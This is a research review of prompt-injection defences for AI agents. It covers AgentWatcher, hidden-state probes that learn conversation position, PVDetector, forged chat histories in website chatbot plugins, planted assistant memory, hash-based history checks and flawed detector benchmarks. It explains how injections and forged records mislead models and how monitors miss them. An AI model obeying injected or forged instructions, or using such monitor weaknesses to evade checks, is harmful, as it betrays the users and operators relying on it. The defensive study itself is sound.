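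The second model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, reads the three passages, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the agent's action and the rules. Under the rules, text that requests work beyond the user's task is an injection, but instructions the agent needs for the task are not. The model briefly explains its reasoning, answers yes or no, and copies out any injection it finds. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples, half of them with injections. For the examples with injections, the reward depended on how closely the copied text matched the real injection, so a correct "yes" earned little or nothing if the model copied from the wrong passage.

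AgentWatcher uses the agent's action to choose which text to read, but its model is instructed to report any injection it finds there, even if the agent wasn't misled. It would therefore probably flag many of the traces that Pramod and colleagues count as harmless.

#### Results on agents

On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1%, and from 22% to zero for a stronger version of the attack. The agent completed 71% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 73% without the monitor. The best of the five other defences left 5–8% of attacks successful, and Meta's PromptGuard left 13% while reducing completed tasks to 40%. Results were similar with six other agents, including GPT-4.1-mini, where attack success fell from 45% to 1%. Completed tasks fell by at most four percentage points. Wang and colleagues report task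 completion instead of a false-positive rate, so a false alarm counts only if it stops the agent from finishing its task.

A version without the tracing step, in which the judge reads all the outside text, performed practically the same on AgentDojo. It also left 1% and 0% of attacks successful, with 70% of tasks completed. The rules, the training and the knowledge of the user's task therefore account for nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark.

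#### Results on long documents

Tracing should matter more when the text is long. Wang and colleagues tested this on six collections of long documents, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the model under attack. The injections tried to make it add a link to a malicious site, promote a product, refuse the request or report a fake system failure. The table gives attack success rates for injections in their plain form:

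| Task | No monitor | Judge reads all outside text | Judge reads traced passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Summarising government reports | 86% | 6% | 6% |
| Answering questions across documents | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Summarising news | 81% | 5% | 5% |
| Finding a passage | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Answering questions about research papers | 11% | 6% | 4% |

The average attack success rate falls from 39% without a monitor to 6% when the judge reads everything and 3% when it reads only the traced passages. Against a combined form of the attack, the rate was at most 2% with either version. Tracing helps on some long documents, but a judge with clear rules worked well without it. The comparison may overstate the benefit of tracing, since the judge's training inputs were cut off at 4,096 tokens and it was therefore poorly prepared for longer ones.

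Some other detectors did very badly on the same documents. With PromptGuard, 86% of plain injections in government reports still succeeded, as many as with no defence. With PIGuard, another trained classifier, 80% succeeded. Signal dilution would produce this pattern, but the results don't show how the performance of any of these detectors, including AgentWatcher, changes as the context grows. Wang and colleagues didn't lengthen the same text step by step and measure detection at each length, and the six collections differ from AgentDojo in subject, task and attack as well as in length.

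These tests do cover a case that Pramod and colleagues left out. An injection that adds an advertisement to a summary is much like the planted hotel review, because the model still does what the user asked. A judge that reads the source text can catch it.

#### False alarms, cost and long runs

Judging content also produces false alarms that checking the agent's action could have prevented. Wang and colleagues describe one from AgentDyn, a newer set of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. A user had asked the agent to buy a pencil set. The inbox contained an email from a friend, Alice, who wanted the user to buy her a light bulb through her account and included her login details. AgentWatcher flagged Alice's email as an injection, although the agent was only verifying a one-time code to complete the pencil order. The mistake is understandable, since the email asks for an unrelated purchase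 with someone else's password. On AgentDyn, AgentWatcher stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 48% of its tasks.

Under another rule, meant to limit such errors, the judge should treat instructions as harmless if they come from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice. The rule didn't help here because the user hadn't mentioned Alice. It is also risky because the user may name a source that strangers can write in, such as a hotel's reviews. The operator has to decide which named sources to trust, and the conversation alone may not contain enough information for that decision.

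AgentWatcher remained fairly effective against injections designed to mislead the judge as well as the agent. On the code-completion documents, 3–9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 21–60% without a monitor.

Its main practical drawback is speed. One check takes 8.2 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so checking 20 tool calls one after another would add almost three minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands or using passwords. For long runs, they suggest tracing through only the most recent tool results. This could miss an early injection that doesn't affect the agent until later. They give no results for this shortened version.

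## Do hidden-state probes detect the injection or its place in the conversation?

AgentWatcher is too slow to run on every tool result, and even a quicker language-model judge takes about a second. An operator can save most of that time by running the slow check only on results that a fast filter flags. The filter doesn't block anything, so a false alarm triggers one unnecessary check rather than interrupting the job. A probe suits this role because it reuses hidden states that the agent's model has already computed.

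### What a linear probe reads

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. These lists are the model's hidden states. A token's hidden state can draw on everything before it, so the one just before the agent's reply can reflect the user's request, the earlier steps and the newest tool result. A linear probe multiplies each number in that list by a weight and adds up the results:

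*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probability that the agent has just read an injection is then 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. After that, each check takes a few thousand multiplications, a tiny amount next to the billions the model needs for every token.

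In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it runs prompt injection probes in many of its products to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. It tested the probes against an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. The probes cut the share of successful attempts from 91% to 18% on Claude Opus 5, but only from 19% to 16% on Claude Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and in 35 on Sonnet 5. Anthropic calls this a stress test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. With these results, Anthropic doesn't describe what the probes read or give a false-alarm rate, so an outsider can't tell how much harmless text they flag.

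### Near-perfect scores on multi-turn agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models as agents in AgentDojo, planning about 61,600 runs for most of the models. In each run, they labelled every moment when the agent was about to reply as positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, and negative otherwise.

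The label records whether the agent was exposed to an injection, not whether it followed the injection. This distinction matters less for a first filter, since the slow check can still dismiss flags for injections that the agent would have resisted.

The researchers trained the probes on 8 combinations of application, system prompt and attack style, then tested them on 16 others in which all three were new. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test. Still, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.965 on attacks from two other collections without further training.

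The agents often followed injections even though their hidden states contained this signal. Dong and colleagues used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

They also considered whether the probes had learned shortcuts, meaning features of the dataset that happen to go with attacks. To test this, they compared AUROC on the training data with AUROC on the unfamiliar combinations. The gap narrowed as they added training data, which they took as a sign that the probes relied less on shortcuts. But this comparison can only reveal a shortcut that works in the training data and fails in the test data. If injections tend to arrive at the same point in the conversation in both datasets, a probe that has learned to recognize that point will do well on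 both.

### Seven numbers that pass the test

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested for a shortcut of this kind in October 2026. They trained a simple classifier that had no access to the model and never saw a word of the conversation. It received seven numbers:

- **Position:** the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool results so far, and whether the latest message is a tool result.
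- **Length:** the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool result, and all tool results together.

In the standard test, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. Probes built with Dong and colleagues' recipe scored 0.97–1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80–0.86.

The seven numbers work so well because the standard test takes its harmless examples from the same attacked runs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. Before the agent opens a file, there is no tool result, so that step is always labeled negative. Then it opens the bill, which an injection has made longer, and that step is labeled positive. Later it reads a short payment confirmation, and that step is labeled negative. A classifier could get all three right by flagging long tool results at the second step.

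A probe could therefore score high on this test without detecting injections at all. That doesn't prove the probes used the shortcut, since they could also have learned to detect injections. To find out, Kale and Vishwanath needed harmless examples from the same point in the conversation as the attacks.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

In the attack on the bill-paying agent, the file includes a formatted message that claims to come from the user and asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. Kale and Vishwanath prepared four other versions of the same moment:

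- **Clean twin:** the agent opens the same file at the same step, but nobody has added anything to it.
- **Harmless look-alike:** the file contains a message in the attack's format, which only says that a planning meeting has moved.
- **Harmless instruction:** the file contains a plain sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- **Plain-text attack:** the file contains the attacker's request without the special formatting.

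A good monitor should flag the original attack and the plain-text attack, but none of the other three. The clean twin is the most direct test for the position shortcut. To check that the twins matched their attacks, the researchers replayed some of the clean runs with the injections put back. In 85–89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

The experiments covered six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, with about 23,000 agent runs per model. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median 80% of clean twins in applications they had been trained on. They also flagged 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions.

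The probes usually scored an attack above its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about injections. However, both scores were often over the threshold. The seven-number classifier did much worse on the same comparison, with an AUROC of 0.65–0.75.

Another possible cause of the false alarms on look-alikes is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. Look-alikes still sound like the user, so a probe that had learned to spot user-like text in tool results would flag them. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test this explanation.

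### Training on matched harmless cases

Their remedy changes the training data. For each attack in the chosen format, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as harmless examples, and the plain-text version as another attack. They also added every moment from runs without attacks. These moments cover every position, so position no longer predicts the label. The look-alikes keep formatting from predicting it.

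They also fitted the probe with a different method, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. To separate the two changes, they trained the new classifier on the standard data as well. The table gives the median share of each type of case that the probes flagged at the default threshold:

| Applications | Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
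| Seen in training | Standard | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Seen in training | New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Seen in training | New classifier, matched data | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Standard | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New | New classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched data | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the matched data accounts for most of the improvement on clean twins and nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes. The new classifier accounts for some of the improvement on clean twins. The probe never trained on harmless instructions, and it still flagged a third of them.

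Kale and Vishwanath then added the new data one type at a time, keeping the layer fixed. The probe trained only on the standard data flagged 57% of twins. Adding twins to the training data cut this to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut it only to 45%. This is good evidence that the probe had partly learned the place in the conversation. Adding twins did little to reduce flags on look-alikes, and adding look-alikes left many twins flagged, so the training needed both.

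Training on harmless look-alikes also fixed the formatting problem less fully than the table suggests, because they all copied one attack format. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other formats, which had appeared only in attacks during training, the probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the format with harmless training examples. The same classifier trained on standard data flagged 92%.

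### A strict threshold hides most of the problem

The probe trained on matched data also caught a median 95% of the attacks the agent had obeyed. This figure uses a stricter threshold than the 17% and 11%, which the researchers set to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. At that threshold, the same classifier caught 91% without the matched data, and the standard probe caught 79%. The difference between 95% and 91% was statistically clear for only one of the six models. Most of the gain in detection therefore came from the classifier, while the matched data mainly reduced false alarms.

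Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many slow checks each probe would cause per million tool results if 1% contained attacks. The table gives medians for the standard probe and for the one with matched data. "Own traffic" means a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the application where the probe will run:

| Applications | Threshold | Slow checks, standard | Slow checks, matched | Obeyed attacks flagged, standard | Obeyed attacks flagged, matched |
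|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Default | 315,000 | 74,000 | 100% | 99% |
| Seen in training | Training applications | 20,000 | 21,000 | 79% | 95% |
| Seen in training | Own traffic | 18,000 | 31,000 | 86% | 94% |
| New | Default | 290,000 | 41,000 | 100% | 88% |
| New | Training applications | 60,000 | 37,000 | 80% | 82% |
| New | Own traffic | 23,000 | 21,000 | 87% | 74% |

At the default threshold and one second per check, the shortcut increases checking time from about 21 hours (74,000 checks) to about 88 hours (315,000 checks). At the stricter thresholds, most of this difference disappears because most clean twins score too low to be flagged, while most obeyed attacks still score high enough. An operator who can tune the threshold on normal traffic could therefore keep a flawed probe and avoid much of the extra checking time.

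The matched data would still help if real traffic contained many messages formatted like attacks. At the threshold from the training applications, the matched probe flagged 2% of look-alikes and the standard probe 22%. For harmless instructions, which are probably more common in a real inbox, the rates were much closer, at 12% and 14%.

The detection figures are rough because each model obeyed only 48 to 163 of the test attacks in familiar applications. The matched probe caught 92% of those that Google's Gemma 4 obeyed, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 100%.

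### New applications and new attackers

To test the probes on new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained them on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but the matched probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. This was partly because the matched probe's scores were lower overall in unfamiliar applications. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their twins slightly better than the standard probe did (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78), so a lower threshold would catch some of the attacks it missed.

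Results also varied a lot between models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the matched probe caught 96% of the original attacks on Qwen3-8B but 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. On four of the six models, the agents ignored most of the attacks the probe missed, which makes those misses less serious.

The researchers also trained a much simpler classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool result, with no access to hidden states or earlier messages. With the matched data, it separated attacks from their twins in familiar applications as well as the probe did, and flagged only 4% of look-alikes. In new applications, using the threshold from the old ones, it caught 38% of the attacks that the agent had obeyed, while the probe caught 82%. The word-count classifier also flagged none of the plain-text attacks in the new applications at the default threshold. Word counts probably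 work best when the attacks repeat the same phrases.

The probes may also have learned to recognise the attacker's account. AgentDojo uses a single attacker account in each application, such as one bank account number for every fraudulent transfer, and Kale and Vishwanath didn't test with fresh accounts. Applications don't share these accounts, however, so recognising them can't explain the signal that remained in new applications.

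Neither probe study tested attackers who optimise their text against the probe. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them, and their probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on both models they tried. But the rewriting was designed to fool the agent, and an injection can do that without evading detection by the probe. Kale and Vishwanath left attacks on the probe out of their study, but they cite earlier work in which attackers changed their inputs so that the hidden states looked harmless.

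### History as a source of shortcuts

A probe that reads the hidden state before the agent's reply has access to the conversation history, even if its designer didn't intend it. Detecting an injection requires some of that history, since Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. But the hidden state also carries information about how far the run has gone. If position separates the training examples well enough, the probe may learn to use position instead of comparing the text with the user's request.

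The probe has therefore partly learned when attacks tend to occur in AgentDojo. In a real inbox, a hostile email could be the first tool result or the fiftieth. A probe that relies on position would raise false alarms where AgentDojo's attacks usually occur and might miss injections elsewhere. Kale and Vishwanath measured the false alarms but didn't move the injections to see how many the probe would miss.

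The same problem could make history look more useful than it is. If a trained monitor does better with the full conversation than with the latest message, the improvement may come only from the extra text revealing the step number. This is unlikely to explain why Pramod and colleagues' action monitors improved with history, because those were prompted general-purpose models that had not been trained on the benchmark. The harmless traces in that study also contained an injection at the same point as the attacks.

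### PVDetector and the direction of a broken rule

Another way to read hidden states is to look for a conflict with the agent's rules, without training on attacks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, developed this for agents with a single purpose, such as an assistant that may discuss only recipes. They prepare about 30 pairs of queries, each with one that breaks the rule ("why should people recycle?") and one that follows it ("how do I make a cake?"). In each layer, they subtract the second query's hidden state from the first's and average the differences, which gives a direction *v*. The score of a new query with hidden state *h* is its projection onto that direction,

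score = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|.

PVDetector combines the scores from selected layers and flags a query if the combined score is above a threshold. In the later layers, attacks scored lower on average than openly off-topic questions but well above permitted ones, so some sign of the broken rule remained. Wang and colleagues report that PVDetector missed fewer than 1% of attacks and took 0.11 seconds per query.

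The direction can't encode when attacks occur in a dataset, because it comes from single non-attack queries under the same system prompt. But it may partly reflect an upcoming refusal rather than a broken rule, since the words most closely associated with it on Llama 3.1 8B include "sorry" and "unable" as well as "irrelevant" and "outside". The example pairs also differ in topic, so an injection that stays on the agent's usual subject, like the planted hotel review, might produce little signal.

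## Can the conversation history itself be trusted?

A monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's requests needs an accurate record of those requests. If someone adds a fake message to the history in which the user asks the agent to send money to a stranger, the transfer will look like one the user requested.

### Where the history is kept

An application that resends the earlier messages with each new one has to store them somewhere. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that let businesses add a chatbot to their website. Some plugins keep the history on the website's or the plugin company's server, and some leave it with the model provider. Others keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message.

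The last arrangement is risky because visitors can change what their browsers send. Unless the server checks the record, it may accept replies the chatbot never wrote. Eight of the 17 plugins accepted the history from the browser without checking it, and about 8,000 websites used them. Visitors could alter the chatbot's earlier replies and, with seven of the eight plugins, add system messages, which should come only from the developer. Training a model to rank instructions by role gives little protection if the attacker can choose the role.

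To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of a shop's chatbot and tested it with 11 models. They placed the attacker's instructions in the user's own message, in a forged reply or in a forged system message. Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages, so they allow the cleanest comparison. The table averages their results over three versions of the shop's system prompt:

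| Attacker's aim | User's own message | Forged reply | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Get help with unrelated coding | 0% | 25% | 61% |
| Misuse a tool that notifies staff | 1% | 25% | 43% |

Kaya and colleagues found an overall three- to eightfold gain from forging the history, but it varied a lot between models. Google's Gemini models misused the tool every time in response to an ordinary user message, so a forged history added nothing. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

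The researchers also tested 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of them, and a forged history worked on about 55%. They had no copies of the real prompts, so these figures depend on their judgement of which replies looked like system prompts.

None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the logs that website owners could read. A monitor using those logs would have checked a different conversation from the one the model received.

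Kaya and colleagues reported the vulnerability to the developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin had moved the history to a server. Another developer replied that some features depend on editing messages, and only added a warning to the log. The seven plugins that remained vulnerable were on roughly 5,700 websites in April 2025. Many of those sites may not have had a working chatbot, since only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers checked from their full sample did.

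### Do models believe an altered record?

A forged reply can also contain a false fact instead of an instruction. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, tested whether models accept such facts. They ran 500 conversations of 15 turns with each of three models. After four truthful turns, they introduced a false claim, such as that one plus one equals one, in one of five ways. The table shows how often the model affirmed the claim from then on:

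| How the false claim appeared | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier reply | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| A step-by-step argument | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| A paper cited by the user | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| A retrieved document | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| An instruction to treat it as true | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

Giovanny and colleagues describe all five as contamination of the conversation, but only the top row involves a falsified stored reply. In the other four, the false claim is in the current message. The high rates are therefore weak evidence about altered history, which these models almost never accepted as true.

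That offers only limited reassurance, because the claims contradicted facts the models had learned in training. Training gives a model no information about whether the user asked for a payment last Tuesday, so a false record of a request might succeed far more often. The forged replies in the chatbot study, which contained instructions, succeeded fairly often.

Despite the zeros for GPT-5.4 Mini, such models may still be vulnerable. In a much shorter test on the related GPT-5.4, a false claim in the history reduced the probability of answering "one plus one" correctly from nearly 100% to about 44%, and the model gave the false answer.

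A model that accepts a false claim may repeat it in its own replies, which then become part of the genuine history. In 26% of the Gemini conversations where this happened, and 5.5% of the GLM ones, the model never returned to the correct answer. Most of the conversations that did recover relapsed later.

### Which checks catch which changes

An application can use a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the text, to detect changes to a stored history. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The application saves the hash after each turn, recomputes it before the next, and restores the last clean copy if the two don't match.

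In a follow-up study, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, compared this with other checks, including digital signatures and an append-only log:

| Check | Altered histories caught | Instruction overrides caught | Clean conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, signature or log | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four text-based defences against injection | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
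| Two filters for text posing as a trusted instruction | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The text-based defences missed most altered histories, probably because a forged reply can look just like a real one. A hash check can detect these alterations, but it can't detect a malicious instruction in the current message because it doesn't evaluate the meaning of the text.

The two filters' results, the best in the table, depended on how the attack was worded. When the researchers reworded the override, Gemini accepted the false claim in 48–50% of replies with the filters and 49% without them.

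Another check compares retrieved documents and tool results with a registry of expected sources and roles. It caught all 120 forged records and flagged none of the 120 genuine ones.

#### The coverage theorem and its assumptions

Giovanny and colleagues present a "coverage theorem" about these checks. It states that the hash check blocks every attack that depends on altering the stored history, that the registry blocks every attack that depends on a detectably false source, and that neither raises false alarms. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

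- The attacker can't change the saved hashes or the registry and doesn't have the keys, and the software that runs the checks is honest. In a test where the attacker could also replace the saved hash, the check detected none of 20 alterations.
- The change is unauthorised. If the application saves a false statement in the normal way, its hash is correct.
- A false source leaves a false record. If an attacker takes over a genuine source, its record still matches the registry.
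- The attack works through a single change. The researchers built 120 conversations in which several entries supported a false claim but each entry looked clean, and no check flagged any of them. In one version, Gemini affirmed the claim in 20% of replies with three such entries and 34% with ten. In another version, neither model tested ever affirmed it.

Under these assumptions, the theorem's claim about stored history is true almost by definition, because it defines a storage attack as one that requires changing the stored text, and a hash detects any such change. The experiments mainly confirm that the software works. It detected all 126 alterations on each of two models and raised no flags in 600 clean conversations.

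Half of those alterations used the step-by-step argument. The follow-up counts this as altered history, but the original study describes the stored reply as true and places the false argument in the current message. The other half are clearer evidence because the stored reply itself was false.

Detecting the alterations also prevented little harm, because the models' replies rarely affirmed the false claim even without detection. GLM affirmed it in 2.7% of replies with the hash check and 2.5% without. The check removed the forged reply every time, so the remaining errors had some other cause.

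Giovanny and colleagues also argue that no check outside the model can detect instruction overrides without false alarms. Their argument, which they call informal, assumes that a check can't distinguish two differently worded messages if they affect the model in the same way, but a check can compare the wording itself. The conclusion may still hold, because the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction from the developer and an attack from anyone else, so a check would also have to identify the sender.

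The hash check added a median delay of 12–14% per turn, which missed the researchers' target of under 5%. Computing a hash takes microseconds, so most of the delay probably came from variation in how fast the hosted models responded.

### Can a model recognise its own replies?

If the application doesn't check the history, the model might still notice a reply that it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they chose questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the opposite answer, and later asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

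Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and never denied writing its own text. It did worst when the researchers had invented a complete earlier reply, the case closest to an altered history. Its balanced accuracy on these replies (the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text) was close to the 50% expected from guessing. This rose to 69–72% when the model could reason before answering or was told what to look for.

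In 28% of the cases with an invented reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without reporting that anything was wrong. The insertion didn't change the model's answer in these cases, but an operator relying on the model to report it would not have learned of it.

A separate test compared 14 models on conversations in which the researchers had replaced some replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced replies from originals, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the models almost never mentioned the replacements when they were only asked to continue the conversation.

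The models also relied partly on superficial clues. Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. On a set of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. A model's statement that it didn't write something is therefore weak evidence of tampering. This kind of recognition also covers only the model's replies, so it wouldn't catch an attacker who altered a user message or a tool result instead.

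### Memory that outlasts the chat

Some assistants save information about a user and add it to later chats. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested whether an attacker could plant instructions in this memory. The concern was that one user of a shared account could plant instructions that affect the next user. In a small test, the attack succeeded 40–100% of the time on ChatGPT, depending on the wording, and every time on Gemini, although Gemini asked for confirmation more often.

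The planted text stayed active after the user cleared the visible chat. In one example, ChatGPT recommended the attacker's website to someone asking about an illness. Wang and colleagues advise people to clear the assistant's memory before and after using a shared account.

A monitor that reads only the current chat would see the recommendation but not the message that caused it. To trace the cause, it would need the memory entry and a record of when and how the assistant saved it. A hash check wouldn't help, because the assistant saved the entry in the normal way.

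### Authenticating the record

Kaya and colleagues recommend keeping the history on a server or with the model provider. If the browser has to hold it, the server can sign each message with a secret key and reject any message without a valid signature. The signatures should also cover the order of the messages, since genuine messages can be misleading if some are missing or rearranged. An application that edits its history, for example to shorten a long conversation, can sign the edited version.

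The same protection can cover data that agents pass to each other. In simulated transfers between two agents, Giovanny and colleagues detected all 40 cases of tampering and raised no false alarms. The protection requires the receiving agent's system to check the data on arrival and the saved hashes to be stored where the attacker can't change them.

Authentication shows that the record is the one the application saved, but its contents may still be false or unsafe. An authenticated history exactly preserves an injection in a hotel review, an attack that the user typed, a false claim that the model accepted, or a planted memory. Authentication also doesn't keep the history secret, and even unaltered history can help an attacker who can read it. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that such access raised the overall attack success rate on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 33.8%. Authentication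 does stop an attacker from hiding or inventing a request by changing the stored text, but a monitor still has to judge the record's contents.

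## How sound are the tests behind the published scores?

An operator choosing a monitor usually knows little about it beyond its published scores, which can change drastically from one test to the next. PIGuard, an openly available detector with 184 million parameters, catches 95% of the injections in one well-known benchmark and 2% in another, with the false-positive rate held at 1% on both. Liu (2026) found this by running fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

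### Has the detector trained on similar data?

Of the three benchmarks, BIPIA puts injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, while AgentDojo and τ-bench have them in tool outputs. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo and τ-bench task without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labeled as injected every output that had changed. In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names, which an outside seller could write.

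The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate for five of the detectors. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks with at least one false alarm at the detector's default threshold:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
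| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though not the attack sentences in Liu's test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. This gave PIGuard no advantage, as it caught 52% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 56% of those with other attacks. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results. Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources that the audit covered, though the search would have missed paraphrases. So a detector seems to need training on text of the same form as the test inputs, and training on the attack sentences alone isn't enough.

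False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo tended to do the same in τ-bench. Operators can therefore learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by running it on their own agent's tool results, which requires no attacks. Ordinary prose is a poor substitute for those results. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of business emails but 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

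#### Email attacks from a later phase

A random split of one dataset into training and test data hides a detector's weakness on attacks that differ from its training data. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, measured this effect with LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which people submitted about 460,000 attacks on an email assistant over two phases. They trained simple word-based classifiers to predict how far each attack would get. F1 for predicting whether the assistant would call a tool fell from 0.527 with a random split to 0.077 when they trained on the first phase and tested on the second. F1 for predicting complete success, which under 1% of the attacks achieved, fell from 0.167 to zero.

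Part of that fall occurred because F1 drops when the thing to detect becomes rarer, and tool calls fell from 11% of attacks to 6% in the second phase. F1 can also make a weak classifier look good when the thing to detect is common. Once the assistant had called a tool, a classifier predicted whether the email would go to the attacker's chosen address with an F1 of 0.939 but an AUROC of only 0.625. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the later stages of an attack are easier to predict, but the F1 was probably high because most of those emails did go to that address.

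Another test ran five off-the-shelf classifiers on two collections, with each classifier using the same threshold for both. NotInject has 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". NVIDIA's Agentic IPI has 1,272 synthetic attacks on agents in nine fields. All five classifiers flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless prompts, but none detected any of the attacks.

Their own method combines a word-based attack classifier, classifiers for the separate stages of an attack, hand-written rules, and a check for emails that request an action the user didn't ask for. A strict version limits false alarms on NotInject, and a lenient version is meant for sending cases to a human reviewer:

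| Monitor | NotInject prompts flagged | NVIDIA attacks caught | F1 on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five off-the-shelf classifiers | 0.9–3.8% | 0% | 0–0.013 |
| Proposed method, strict | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.732 |
| Proposed method, lenient | 27.7% | 100% | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge, strict | 1.8% | 75.2% | 0.625 |

The proposed method was trained on BIPIA, so its score there partly reflects familiarity with that dataset. On the NVIDIA attacks, which were new to it, the strict version missed nearly all of them. The lenient version caught 100%, but this is weak evidence that it works well because the NVIDIA collection contains no harmless cases on which to measure false alarms.

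The check against the user's request is the part closest to monitoring conversation history. Adding it to the strict version raised F1 on BIPIA from 0.183 to 0.732 but lowered recall on the NVIDIA attacks from 12.4% to 2.3%.

### Do the harmless cases match the attacks?

If the attacked pages in a test come from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, a detector can score well by recognising forums. *BrowseSafe++* avoids this with 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Kale and Vishwanath made much the same kind of clean twins for AgentDojo.

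In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a live website. The researchers started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read over a year and that a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged as suspicious. After removing duplicates, they had three large models judge each page twice and kept the page if at least four of the six verdicts were "injection". About 5% of the pages passed. Another model then rewrote the text around each injection to protect privacy but left the injection itself unchanged.

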